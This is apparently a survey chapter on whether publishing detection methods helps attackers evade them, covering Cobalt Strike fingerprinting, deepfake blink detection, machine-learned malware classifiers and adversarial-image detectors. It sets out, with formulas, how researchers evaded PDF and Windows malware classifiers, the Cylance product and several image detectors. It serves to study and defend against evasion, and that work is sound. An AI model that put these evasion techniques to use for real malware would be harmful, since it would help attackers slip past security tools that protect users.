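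Fox-IT's *How an anomalous space led to fingerprinting* (2019) describes a stray space that identified Cobalt Strike servers. The space had probably been present since Cobalt Strike's first release in 2012, and Fox-IT had used it privately to find servers for about a year and a half. On January 2, 2019, Cobalt Strike's developer released version 3.13, which removed the space, and mentioned the change in the release notes. Fox-IT published its method on February 26, along with a list of 7,718 servers identified in scans since January 2015. The list included legitimate testers' servers and possibly those of some unrelated NanoHTTPD users.

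By the time Fox-IT published, the number of servers showing the space had been falling since the start of the year, most likely because of the new version. Help Net Security's *Bug in Cobalt Strike pentesting tool used to identify malicious servers* reports that Fox-IT went public because of the fix, whereas publication is usually assumed to cause the loss of a signal. Fox-IT had kept the method private until then, but believed the developer had learned of the space's value to defenders, though it did not say how.

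Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, then repeated Fox-IT's search to see whether the publicity had changed anything further. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers*, it reported 388 servers seen for the first time in February 2019 and 90 in April. That drop may overstate the response to publication, because the scans had also picked up 248 devices in a single network that were active only on February 1, which Recorded Future treated as an anomaly. If the 388 included those devices, the real fall was from 140 to 90, and the new software version could account for much of it.

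Servers that were already running changed much less. In April, 441 of the recorded servers were still online and still showed the space, and servers still stayed online for about 70 days on average. Their operators had apparently done nothing, even though Fox-IT had published the servers' addresses.

On February 19, a week before Fox-IT's report, Cobalt Strike's developer published a study listing several ways to recognize the servers. The most reliable was a default security certificate, a file that identifies a server when it sets up an encrypted connection. New versions of Cobalt Strike removed the space automatically, but operators had to replace the certificate themselves. Recorded Future found that newly installed servers tended to run the updated software but keep the default certificate. Both signals were public, so the difference suggests that the software update changed more servers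 than the publicity did.

Recorded Future offered several explanations for why the operators didn't act. Pirated copies don't receive official updates, some operators may not follow security research, and most victims weren't looking for these servers. Even FIN6, a criminal group known for stealing payment card data, left the default certificate on two of its servers, and both were still active after researchers exposed the campaign.

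These counts include only the servers that a search can find, so a fall may mean that operators shut their servers down, updated them or hid them. NCC Group's *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, which describes a later collection of data from such servers, notes that properly hidden ones are missing from it. The 441 servers that stayed visible are therefore firmer evidence than the decline in new ones. Recorded Future (2022) again found Cobalt Strike more often than any other type of control server, at 23.7% of those identified, while acknowledging that its methods favor known threats.

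### Blinking in fake videos

Early in 2018 a program called DeepFake made it easy to replace one person's face in a video with another's. That June, Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) proposed in *In Ictu Oculi* to detect these altered videos by their lack of blinking. The program rarely produced closed eyes because it learned a face from photographs, and few published photographs show people with their eyes closed.

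The detector locates the eyes in each frame of a video and uses a neural network to estimate whether they are open or closed. The network also uses earlier frames, which helps when a single frame is ambiguous. The detection statistic is how often the person blinks, compared with the normal human rate.

According to figures that Li and colleagues cite, people at rest blink about 17 times a minute. If blinks occurred independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none in t minutes would be e^(−17t), or about 18% for a six-second clip and 0.02% for a thirty-second one. People blink only about 4.5 times a minute while reading, which raises the chance of seeing no blink in thirty seconds to about 11%. Li and colleagues pointed out that politicians on camera are probably often reading, so a threshold suited to conversation could produce false alarms for the people forgers might imitate.

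For the published test, the group collected 50 real videos of about thirty seconds each, used 40 to train the network and 10 to test it, and made 49 fake ones. The network's AUROC of 0.99 measured how well it distinguished open eyes from closed ones, not real videos from fake ones. The group chose only real videos that contained at least one blink, so the collection couldn't show how often the detector would flag a real person who didn't blink. *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, Lyu's article for general readers, reported a detection rate above 95%.

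Lyu also warned in that article that the method was not a permanent solution, because people could train their programs on more varied images. In June 2019 he reported in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that the latest fakes had adapted. Communications of the ACM's *Outsmarting Deepfake Video* also says that fakes changed soon after the blinking results came out. It adds that a fake video of Ukraine's president in March 2022 showed him blinking, although the video was otherwise crude.

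Lyu believes that publication contributes to such changes. In a Forcepoint podcast interview, *It's All in the (Deepfake) Experience*, he said that researchers share their detection methods openly and that the makers of fakes can use those methods to improve. He described a similar sequence with mismatched reflections in the two eyes of an artificial face, which later programs largely corrected with more training data. Communications of the ACM reports that Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at Berkeley, and his group withheld the code of a detector for fake videos of world leaders in the hope of slowing the forgers' progress.

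Lyu knows the field well, but his account doesn't establish that the paper caused the change. A face that never blinks looks wrong to ordinary viewers, so anyone trying to make a convincing video had a reason to fix it. Training on video instead of photographs would fix it even if the maker wasn't trying to evade detectors.

More recent cases show that a signal can fail without deliberate evasion. Some detectors looked for the slight changes in skin color that accompany a heartbeat, on the assumption that fake faces would lack them. *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race* (Schneier, 2025) reports research showing that high-quality fakes unintentionally keep the heartbeat of the person in the source video. Lyu wrote in January 2026 that newer video models no longer produce the flicker and distortion around the eyes and jaw that investigators once relied on (University at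 Buffalo, 2026). Developers had designed these models to keep faces and movement consistent from frame to frame. Consistency makes any video look better, so developers would probably have removed those flaws even if nobody had used them for detection.

### The simplicity of real attacks

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues from three case studies and other evidence that people who attack real machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. Academic papers often assume instead that the attacker runs an optimization algorithm against the detector. The evidence on malware and bots is consistent with the paper's argument. Most of the low-entropy malware used elementary scrambling, the bots shuffled a list, and many Cobalt Strike operators changed nothing.

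A simple attack can still depend on knowing what a detector measures. A malware author can pad a packed program to lower its entropy without any optimization, but has little reason to do so without knowing or guessing that entropy matters. In the general formula for adaptive attacks, this author has an evasion term but no attack optimizer, and makes one change by hand, then checks whether it works. The finding that attackers rarely use sophisticated algorithms therefore doesn't show that publishing detection statistics is harmless. A simple detection formula may help an unsophisticated attacker more than a complicated formula would.

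Most of these attackers also did not devise the evasion themselves. Cobalt Strike's users lost the stray space when they installed a new version, one Java tool accounted for the shuffled greetings, and people who make fake videos get more convincing faces by switching to a newer model. If publishing a signal affects attacks outside research, it probably does so mainly through the relatively few people who write the tools, and counts of servers, files or connections can't show what those people had read.

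## Machine-learned malware detectors, open and closed, 2013 to 2026

Many antivirus products include a static classifier, a machine-learned model that predicts whether a file is malicious by examining its contents without running it. Researchers have attacked several published classifiers and a commercial one whose maker kept the design private, which allows a rough comparison between open and closed detectors.

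### How a static classifier scores a file

The classifier converts a file into numerical features that describe properties such as its size, the libraries it uses and its byte entropy, then combines these features into one score.

The best-known open example is EMBER, which Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth released in 2018 as both a dataset and a classifier. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, describe the 2018 dataset as covering 1.1 million Windows programs, 900,000 for training and 200,000 for testing. The classifier is a large set of decision trees. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the features and returns a number, positive if the answers suggest malware and negative if they don't. If tree k returns tₖ(x), the detection statistic is

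s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σₖ tₖ(x)))

A sum of zero gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95.

MalConv, another open model, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes in blocks of 500 and learns which patterns distinguish malware, without hand-chosen features. EMBER2024, a successor to the EMBER dataset, covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats and includes malware that antivirus products initially missed.

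Harmless files greatly outnumber malicious ones on most computers, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that operators often set a high detection threshold for this reason. An attacker then doesn't have to lower a malicious file's score as much to evade detection.

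Malware is harder to alter than an image. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* explains that an image with one slightly changed pixel is still an image, whereas changing one byte of a program may stop it from running. An attacker may know which feature values look harmless to a detector and still be unable to build a working program that has them. Ceschin and Botacin (2021), in *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning*, complain that many published methods produce malware that doesn't work. Measuring a joint evasion rate therefore requires running the altered files as well as scoring them.

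### Evading PDF classifiers with less and less information

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a study first presented in 2013, tested classifiers for PDF documents, which can carry malicious code. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a document's internal structure. The group used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half of them for training and half for testing. Removing parts of a PDF can break it, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. The attack solved

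minimize g(x) − λ · D(x), subject to x ≥ x⁰

where g(x) is the classifier's score, x⁰ is the original set of keyword counts, D(x) measures how closely the altered counts resemble those of known harmless files, and λ is a weight. The file is harmful from the start and the additions leave it so, which is why the formula needs no separate term for the attacker's goal.

The group simulated one attacker with perfect knowledge of the target classifier and one with limited knowledge, who trained a substitute on 100 other files labeled by the target. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the attacker with perfect knowledge almost always evaded the simplest classifier after adding five to ten keywords. The attacker with limited knowledge did only slightly worse, so keeping the fitted parameters private would have offered little protection.

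The neural networks in the study at first seemed much harder to evade, because small changes to most malicious files barely affected their scores and left the optimizer with no direction to follow. Adding D(x) provided one, and evasion rose markedly. Biggio and colleagues worked with keyword counts and did not report running any altered files, although they argued that the files would be straightforward to build.

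Their less-informed attacker still knew the features. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) assumed an attacker who had only a rough idea of what a classifier might measure, but who could submit any number of files and see each one's score. They tried their program, EvadeML, on two published PDF classifiers. PDFrate consists of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious." Hidost checks for 6,087 possible paths through a document's structure. Hidost's designers had tested it against the strongest imitation attack they could think of, which raised the number of missed files from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

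EvadeML randomly alters a malicious file, scores the results, and runs them on an isolated machine to check that they still try to contact the same internet addresses. It keeps the more promising versions and repeats the process. For each of 500 malicious files, it found at least one working version that evaded PDFrate and at least one that evaded Hidost. On one desktop computer, the searches took about a week for PDFrate and two days for Hidost. If a complete search counts as one attempt, the joint evasion rate was 100% for both classifiers, though most of the individual versions failed.

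Xu and colleagues traced the failures to features that were only accidentally connected with malware. PDFrate, for instance, had learned to associate fonts with harmless documents, because attackers seldom bothered to put any text in malicious PDFs.

Hiding the score would not have prevented evasion. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes an attack that used only each classifier's decision to accept or reject a modified file. The attack also evaded both classifiers with every one of the same 500 files.

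These attacks did not depend on reading about the detectors, but published code did help them. Xu and colleagues chose PDFrate and Hidost partly because open-source versions were available, and ran those versions on their own machine to avoid flooding an online service with altered malware. An attacker can query a local copy any number of times without alerting anyone, whereas the operator of a hosted detector could have noticed a week of near-identical malicious files.

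Knowing more about a detector can also save an attacker effort, even when it doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), on Android malware, considers five levels of attacker knowledge and explains that better-informed attackers need to make fewer changes to their malware.

### Public evasion contests

From 2019 to 2021, security companies ran yearly contests in which entrants altered 50 pieces of Windows malware to get them past several classifiers. An automated system ran each entry to check that it still behaved like the original. Entrants knew less about the classifiers each year.

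| Year | What attackers knew about the classifiers | Winner's evasions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Code and fitted parameters of all three | 150 of 150 |
| 2020 | Full details of one; the other two known only to the teams that built them | 150 of 150 |
| 2021 | Six entrants' models, open to queries only | 196 of 300 |

Endgame, which sponsored the first contest, sold its own machine-learned detector and argued that obscurity provides no security. The contest's targets were EMBER, MalConv and a variant called non-negative MalConv. The organizers had adjusted the thresholds so that every original file triggered an alarm, which made MalConv and its variant useless in practice. Ceschin and colleagues measured false positive rates on the 448 program files of a clean Windows installation and found 71% for MalConv, 88% for the non-negative variant and 0% for EMBER. Their altered malware still evaded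 all three.

The 2020 contest came closer to comparing open and closed detectors. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), everyone received EMBER, but only their developers knew how the other two models worked. One came from Ceschin and Botacin, who also won the attackers' contest. The other was PEberus, from a team at the Technical University of Braunschweig. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes PEberus as combining several classifiers with checks for suspicious file structures and a memory of earlier submissions.

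Ceschin and Botacin began with a generic attack, which got 36 of the 50 files past EMBER, 8 past their own model and none past PEberus. How much they knew about each model doesn't fully explain these results, since they knew their own best but got more files past EMBER. PEberus's designers had built it specifically to resist evasion, so its early success may have owed more to its design than to secrecy.

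They next designed an attack against their own model, and 21 of the files it produced also evaded PEberus, which they had never seen. After one more change, all 50 evaded it. The whole effort took 741 queries, or about five for each successful evasion. The runner-up had 47 evasions. Outside the contest, CUJO AI submitted ten of the altered files to VirusTotal, where the average detection rate across antivirus products was 62%, compared with 79% for the originals.

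No one achieved a perfect score against the six models of 2021. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that attackers evaded the best models in less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. This average makes the models look safer than they were against skilled attackers. One contestant sent 55,701 queries for 114 evasions, while Ceschin and Botacin sent 600 for 196.

Attackers also evaded Ceschin and Botacin's own model least often. CUJO AI attributes part of their advantage as attackers to knowing their own defense, but people who can build a good detector are probably also good at attacking other detectors. The contests had no equally skilled entrants without that knowledge, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

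### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a small company in Sydney, announced a way to evade CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that relied heavily on a machine-learned classifier. Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought, had not published the model.

Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that Skylight's two researchers bought the product and reverse-engineered it to learn which features it examined and how much each contributed to the score. Cylance said that its model used about four million features, and the researchers at first feared that finding the important ones would take weeks or months. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, their sources included patents, public talks, and the product's own logs, which recorded each file's score.

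About 84% of the 384 malicious files in Skylight's main test got past Cylance's product. The CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, reported in its public warning *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the bypass succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's internal tests. Skylight went to the press before contacting Cylance, but withheld an essential detail to give the company time to respond.

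Three days after the announcement, BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It later asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to try Skylight's technique and others on the updated product. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product detected every altered file, but does not give the number of files or the false positive rate.

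The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop this attack and make similar ones take more work. It doubted that the update had removed the underlying weakness, because attackers could probably still exploit the remaining features.

Keeping the model private forced Skylight to buy the product and take it apart, but did not stop two determined people. Nobody knows how many others the effort deterred, or whether criminals had already found the same flaw. Cylance could send its customers an update within days because it was maintaining a product, while the open research models in the contests stayed fixed because nobody was maintaining them. A company could update a published detector just as quickly.

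### Monotonic classifiers

Many of these attacks work by adding material, as the good-word attacks on spam filters did. A monotonic classifier rules this out by never lowering its score when a feature increases. Write x ≤ x′ when every feature in x′ is at least as large as in x. The classifier is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies s(x) ≤ s(x′)

If adding content can only raise the features or leave them unchanged, a file that scores above the threshold stays above it whatever the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows the complete formula.

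An invented example shows the benefit and drawback of a monotonic classifier. An ordinary classifier gives a program 3 points for each suspicious function, subtracts 1 point for each common harmless phrase, and flags scores above 5. Malware with three suspicious functions scores 9, but adding four harmless phrases lowers its score to 5, and it escapes detection. A monotonic classifier can't subtract points for the phrases, so the malware still scores 9. But a legitimate program with two suspicious functions and four harmless phrases now scores 6 instead of 2, which causes a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 6 prevents the false alarm, but the monotonic classifier then misses malware with two suspicious functions and no harmless phrases, which the ordinary classifier would have caught.

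*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) tested a monotonic classifier on more than a million programs. The classifier detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from an unrestricted classifier. Microsoft announced in 2019 that its Defender antivirus used monotonic classifiers alongside other kinds, and PEberus included one in the 2020 contest. Neither case shows how much protection the monotonic classifiers provided on their own.

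The monotonicity guarantee covers only added features. EvadeML evaded Hidost with 2,859 versions, of which 761 (27%) only added features. The rest removed features, usually while adding others, so monotonicity would not necessarily have stopped them. Packing can also hide content that a classifier would flag as suspicious.

Non-negative MalConv allows no negative weights, a restriction its designers intended to make it respond only to evidence of malice. Adding random data to files had little effect on it, but Ceschin and colleagues found that adding large amounts of text from legitimate programs let many files evade it. A fully monotonic detector could not have failed this way, so restricting the weights evidently did not make the whole calculation monotonic.

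According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), a full guarantee requires both the step that converts a file into features and the step that scores them to be monotonic. Histograms, which EMBER uses, typically fail this test. For example, if a feature is the share of a file taken up by one byte value, adding other bytes lowers it. The paper also proves that any classifier robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic one with suitably processed features. Finding features that satisfy the condition and still distinguish malware from ordinary software is difficult in practice. The paper's system, ERDALT, learns them together with the classifier.

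In November 2026, *More Is Never Less* proposed a less demanding way to make detectors robust to added content. It combines monotonicity with multiple-instance learning, which Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge had used against good-word attacks on spam filters.

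## Detectors of altered images, 2017 to 2022

Image classifiers are convenient for studying evasion because a slightly altered image, unlike altered malware, is still usable. An attack optimizer can therefore follow the model's gradients without checking that the result still works. Early attempts to make classifiers answer correctly on adversarial examples mostly failed. By 2017 several groups were instead trying to detect and reject such images, which seemed easier.

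### Ten detectors from seven papers

In May 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers, all published within about a year. They used two standard sets of small images. MNIST has 70,000 grayscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, and is much harder to classify.

An attacker who may change an image without limit can always succeed, if necessary by replacing a truck with an airplane. Carlini and Wagner therefore measured how large a change each attack needed. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the distortion is

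‖x′ − x‖ = √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²)

where i runs over all the pixel values. A detector adds robustness if it forces the attacker to make a larger change. Fooling an unprotected MNIST classifier took an average distortion of 2.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to shifting each of the 784 pixels by about 0.07.

The table summarizes their results for an attacker who doesn't know about the detector and for one who knows everything about it.

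| What the detector uses | Unaware attacker | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial examples | Flags 98.5% on MNIST | MNIST distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| A second network that reads the image | Flags 98% on MNIST | MNIST distortion rises to 2.31 |
| A second network that reads hidden states | Flags 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | CIFAR-10 distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
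| Minor patterns of variation in the image | Works on MNIST, finds nothing on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST |
| A classifier that sees only the main patterns | No separate test | Less robust than an ordinary classifier of a better design |
| Patterns of variation in hidden states | Flags 92% of harmless MNIST images and 98% of harmless CIFAR-10 images | No separate test |
| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | Finds no difference | No separate test |
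| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST distortion rises to 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random changes to the network | Flags 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST distortion rises to 3.68, CIFAR-10 distortion about fivefold to 1.1 |
| Blurring the image | Undoes 80% of weaker attacks on MNIST | No increase |

Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors they tested were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

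The detector in the first row, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, flagged nearly every attack by someone unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time with only 10% more distortion. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) describes the detector in the third row, a small network attached to a classifier's inner layers and trained to output the probability that an image was adversarial. Evading it took 34% more distortion. With or without the detector, though, the distortion needed was only about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

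Carlini and Wagner also attacked a Grosse detector whose parameters they treated as unknown. They trained a substitute on different images, attacked the substitute, and tried the altered images on the real detector. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3. Under the same conditions, an attack on an unprotected classifier also succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.1. Keeping the parameters private more than doubled the distortion an attacker needed, but nearly all of that increase came from hiding the classifier, and the detector raised the distortion by only 4%.

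Whether a detector's code was public made little difference to the outcome. Carlini and Wagner asked for the code for seven of the ten detectors but did not get it, so they rebuilt those detectors from the papers.

In the paper that introduced their detector, Metzen and colleagues also described an attack designed to increase the errors of both the classifier and the detector, and they proposed training the detector against it. Carlini and Wagner did not report testing a detector trained this way.

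### Kernel density estimation

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) proposed two of the ten detectors. Feinman and colleagues started from the observation that natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, since most arrangements of pixels look like noise. An adversarial change alters the classifier's answer without altering what the picture shows. They assumed that such a change must push the image away from the region where natural images lie.

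They looked for this displacement in the network's last hidden layer, which tends to place images of the same kind close together. Let φ(x) be the hidden state for image x, and suppose the classifier assigns x to class t. If X_t is the set of training images in that class, the kernel density is

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²), summed over every s in X_t

A training image's contribution to the sum falls from almost 1 when it is close to x to almost 0 when it is far away, and the constant σ, called the bandwidth, sets how quickly it falls. The detector flags images with low density, or equivalently a high −log K(x).

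Suppose σ is 1 and the class has only two training images. If an image x lies at distances 0.5 and 1 from them, K(x) is the average of e^(−0.25) and e^(−1), or about 0.57, and −log K(x) is about 0.6. For another image at distances 2 and 3, K(x) is about 0.009 and −log K(x) is about 4.7, so a threshold of 3 would flag this image but not the closer one.

Early evidence supported the idea. As an attack gradually altered MNIST digits, their density fell for the true class and rose for the wrong one. The wrong class's density usually overtook the true class's at about the point where the classifier changed its answer. Feinman and colleagues expected altered images to approach the wrong class without reaching it. They combined kernel density with their second statistic, a measure of the network's uncertainty, and reported an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST. Some of their harmless images contained random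 noise, so the detector was not simply recognizing noise.

Two months later, Carlini and Wagner turned the same formula into an evasion term:

E(x′) = max(−log K(x′) − ε, 0)

where ε is a typical value of −log K for ordinary images. The term is zero when the altered image is at least as typical of its new class as ordinary images are, and it grows as the image becomes less typical. The attack optimizer minimized

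‖x′ − x‖² + c · (A(x′) + E(x′))

where A(x′) measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong answer and c is a weight. This is the general form of an adaptive attack with a further term that keeps the change small.

The attack worked on MNIST, but evading the detector raised the average distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people could begin to notice the alterations. An attacker without the defender's reference images succeeded with the same distortion by estimating the density from a small separate set of images.

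On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made without regard to the detector had a higher density than the original image in 80% of cases, so attackers did not need an evasion term. The detector's assumption that adversarial examples have a lower density than the originals was wrong for these images, and keeping the formula secret would not have helped.

### Uncertainty under dropout

Feinman and colleagues' second detector uses dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The detector runs the network L times with different parts switched off. If F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r, the detection statistic is

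U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵣ F_r(x)‖²

U(x) is the total variance of the outputs, so it is 0 if every run gives the same answer. If half the runs assign probability 1 to "cat" and the other half assign probability 1 to "dog", the first part of the formula is 1, the second is 0.5, and U(x) is 0.5. The hope was that natural images would get consistent answers and adversarial ones would not.

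Carlini and Wagner first tried an attack that folded U(x) into a combined score, the approach that had worked against other detectors. The detector still flagged 60% of the results. They found that U(x) varied in a way that gave the optimizer no useful direction to follow. They then dropped U(x) from the score and looked for images that many random versions of the network would misclassify in the same way. That attack succeeded 98% of the time.

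They considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, because evading it required extra distortion. On CIFAR-10 the changes were five times the usual size but still invisible to people. A designer who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector caught most adaptive attacks.

### Quirks of the attacks and the data

Several detectors relied on real but incidental differences between altered and natural images. One used principal component analysis, which describes images as combinations of patterns, ranked by how much of the variation in the data each accounts for. The lowest-ranked patterns contributed much more to adversarial MNIST digits than to natural ones.

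Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the edges of the images. MNIST centers each digit in a larger frame, so pixels near the border are almost always exactly black. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation. Existing attacks set off the detector because they made small changes everywhere, including the border, but an attack does not need to change the border. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the detector did not distinguish natural images from adversarial ones.

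Other detectors had learned patterns specific to particular attacks. The Metzen detector recognized 99% of adversarial examples from the simple, fast methods its designers had trained it on. Against a stronger optimizer that made smaller changes, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train flagged 81% of adversarial examples and 28% of harmless images. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

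The designers had studied adversarial examples made by the few methods that existed then, and assumed that all adversarial examples would share a property they found in those. But those methods scored an image only on whether the model got it wrong and how small the change was. Any other property, including the one a detector looked for, was a side effect that an attacker could remove by changing the score.

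### A detector that failed without an evasion term

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses, one of them a detection method, from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods were robust against an attacker with white-box access. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, which were missing, random or too extreme to guide an optimizer. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual attacks could not find them. Using attacks tailored to each defense, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

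One of the seven was a detection method based on local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which describes how an image's neighbors are spaced. Let r₁ to r_k be the distances from x to its k nearest neighbors in a set of normal images, in increasing order. The estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / ((1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k))

With three neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 4, the LID is about 1.4. At distances 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 7.1, because the neighbors are all about equally far away. The method computes this value at each layer of the network, and a simple classifier combines the results. Adversarial examples from existing attacks had a noticeably higher LID than normal images.

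The method's designers had tried adding a penalty for high LID to an attack, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain that an image's nearest neighbors change as the optimizer alters it, so moving toward the current neighbors does not reliably lower the score. They add that the attack had no limit on distortion and should therefore always have succeeded, so a success rate of 0% indicated a problem with the attack.

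Athalye and colleagues left LID out of the attack's score and produced adversarial examples that the classifier misjudged with high confidence. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. If fooling the classifier and escaping the detector are uncorrelated, about 95% of the altered images did both. LID's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had meant it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. Even so, attackers who tried to evade the published formula did worse than an attacker who had never seen it would have done.

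### The odds test and the reply to it

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and observes how the classifier's scores change. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest one. Let f_y(x) be the score of the chosen class y and f_z(x) that of another class z. The detector measures how much noise η raises class z relative to class y:

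g(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

It subtracts the average of g for normal images with the same pair of classes, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the result over many samples of noise. It flags the image if this score exceeds a threshold for any class z.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier scores "dog" at 10 and "cat" at 8. Adding noise changes the scores to 8 and 7.5, which narrows the gap from 2 to 0.5, so g is 1.5. If g averages 0.2 for normal pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardized value is 3.25, which is unusually high.

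Roth and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial change depends on the exact details of one image, so adding noise should partly undo it and move the scores back toward the true class. Their detector flagged 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate below 1%. Against an attack designed to keep working under noise, it flagged 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. They concluded that even an attacker aware of the defense could not evade it.

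*The Odds are Odd* was first posted in February 2019. That July, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) presented an attack that made an altered image's scores resemble the average scores of normal images in the target class, both with and without noise. Its results for one network and noise level, at a 5% false positive rate, show how much the choice of attack mattered.

| Attack | True positive rate of the odds test |
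|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 99.9% |
| Designed to keep working under noise | 48.8% |
| Imitates the scores of normal images | 2.2% |

Each attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time, so the last attack both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector at least 97% of the time. The detector flagged these attacks less often than it flagged harmless images.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on images from their own attack, and it caught 62.7% of them. An attack aimed at the new detector reduced that to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the detector caught 83.1% of images from the original attack but only 2.9% from a fresh attack against it. They concluded that the scores of normal and adversarial images do not fundamentally differ.

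Publication clearly led to this attack, since Hosseini and colleagues were replying to a particular paper. But evading the detector may not have required knowledge of its formula. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tried an older, general technique that makes an image's scores match those of one normal image from another class. Its objective did not include noise, although they chose the technique after studying the odds test. The detector flagged 17% of the results, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise. When the attack also took noise into account, detection fell to zero.

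### Why designers' own tests were too weak

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, several of them detectors. Almost no designers tested their defenses against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020, so most of the designers of these thirteen had already tried to break their own work. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen far below what their designers had reported, using only known techniques.

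A common weakness was that designers often built adaptive attacks by adding a detection penalty to a standard attack. The optimizer then minimizes only the total. In an invented example, A(x) measures how far an image is from fooling the classifier, E(x) measures how far it is from evading the detector, and an attack succeeds when both reach zero. An image with A = 0 and E = 3 fools the classifier but sets off the detector, while one with A = 1 and E = 1 fails on both counts. With equal weights, the optimizer selects the second image because its total is lower. Different weights may help, but the right ones can vary from image to image, and each further term makes them harder to find.

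One of the thirteen defenses flags an image if the classifier's prediction changes too much under noise, or if an attack takes too many steps to change the prediction. Its designers tested it with an attack whose score had four parts. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first part, which rewarded fooling the classifier, outweighed the other three so heavily that they had no effect. Their attack searched directly for images that passed both checks. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the altered images.

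Optimizing some scores perfectly would still not produce a successful attack. Another defense gives each class its own detector, and the designers' attack tried to raise the scores of every detector except the one for the true class. An image only has to satisfy the detector for the class the classifier chose, so the attack wasted much of the small change it was allowed. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to withstand their attacks because its designers seemed to have done everything right. At a false positive rate of 5%, attacking with a score aimed at one class at a time reduced the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. The accuracy of a second version of the defense fell from 55% to 37%.

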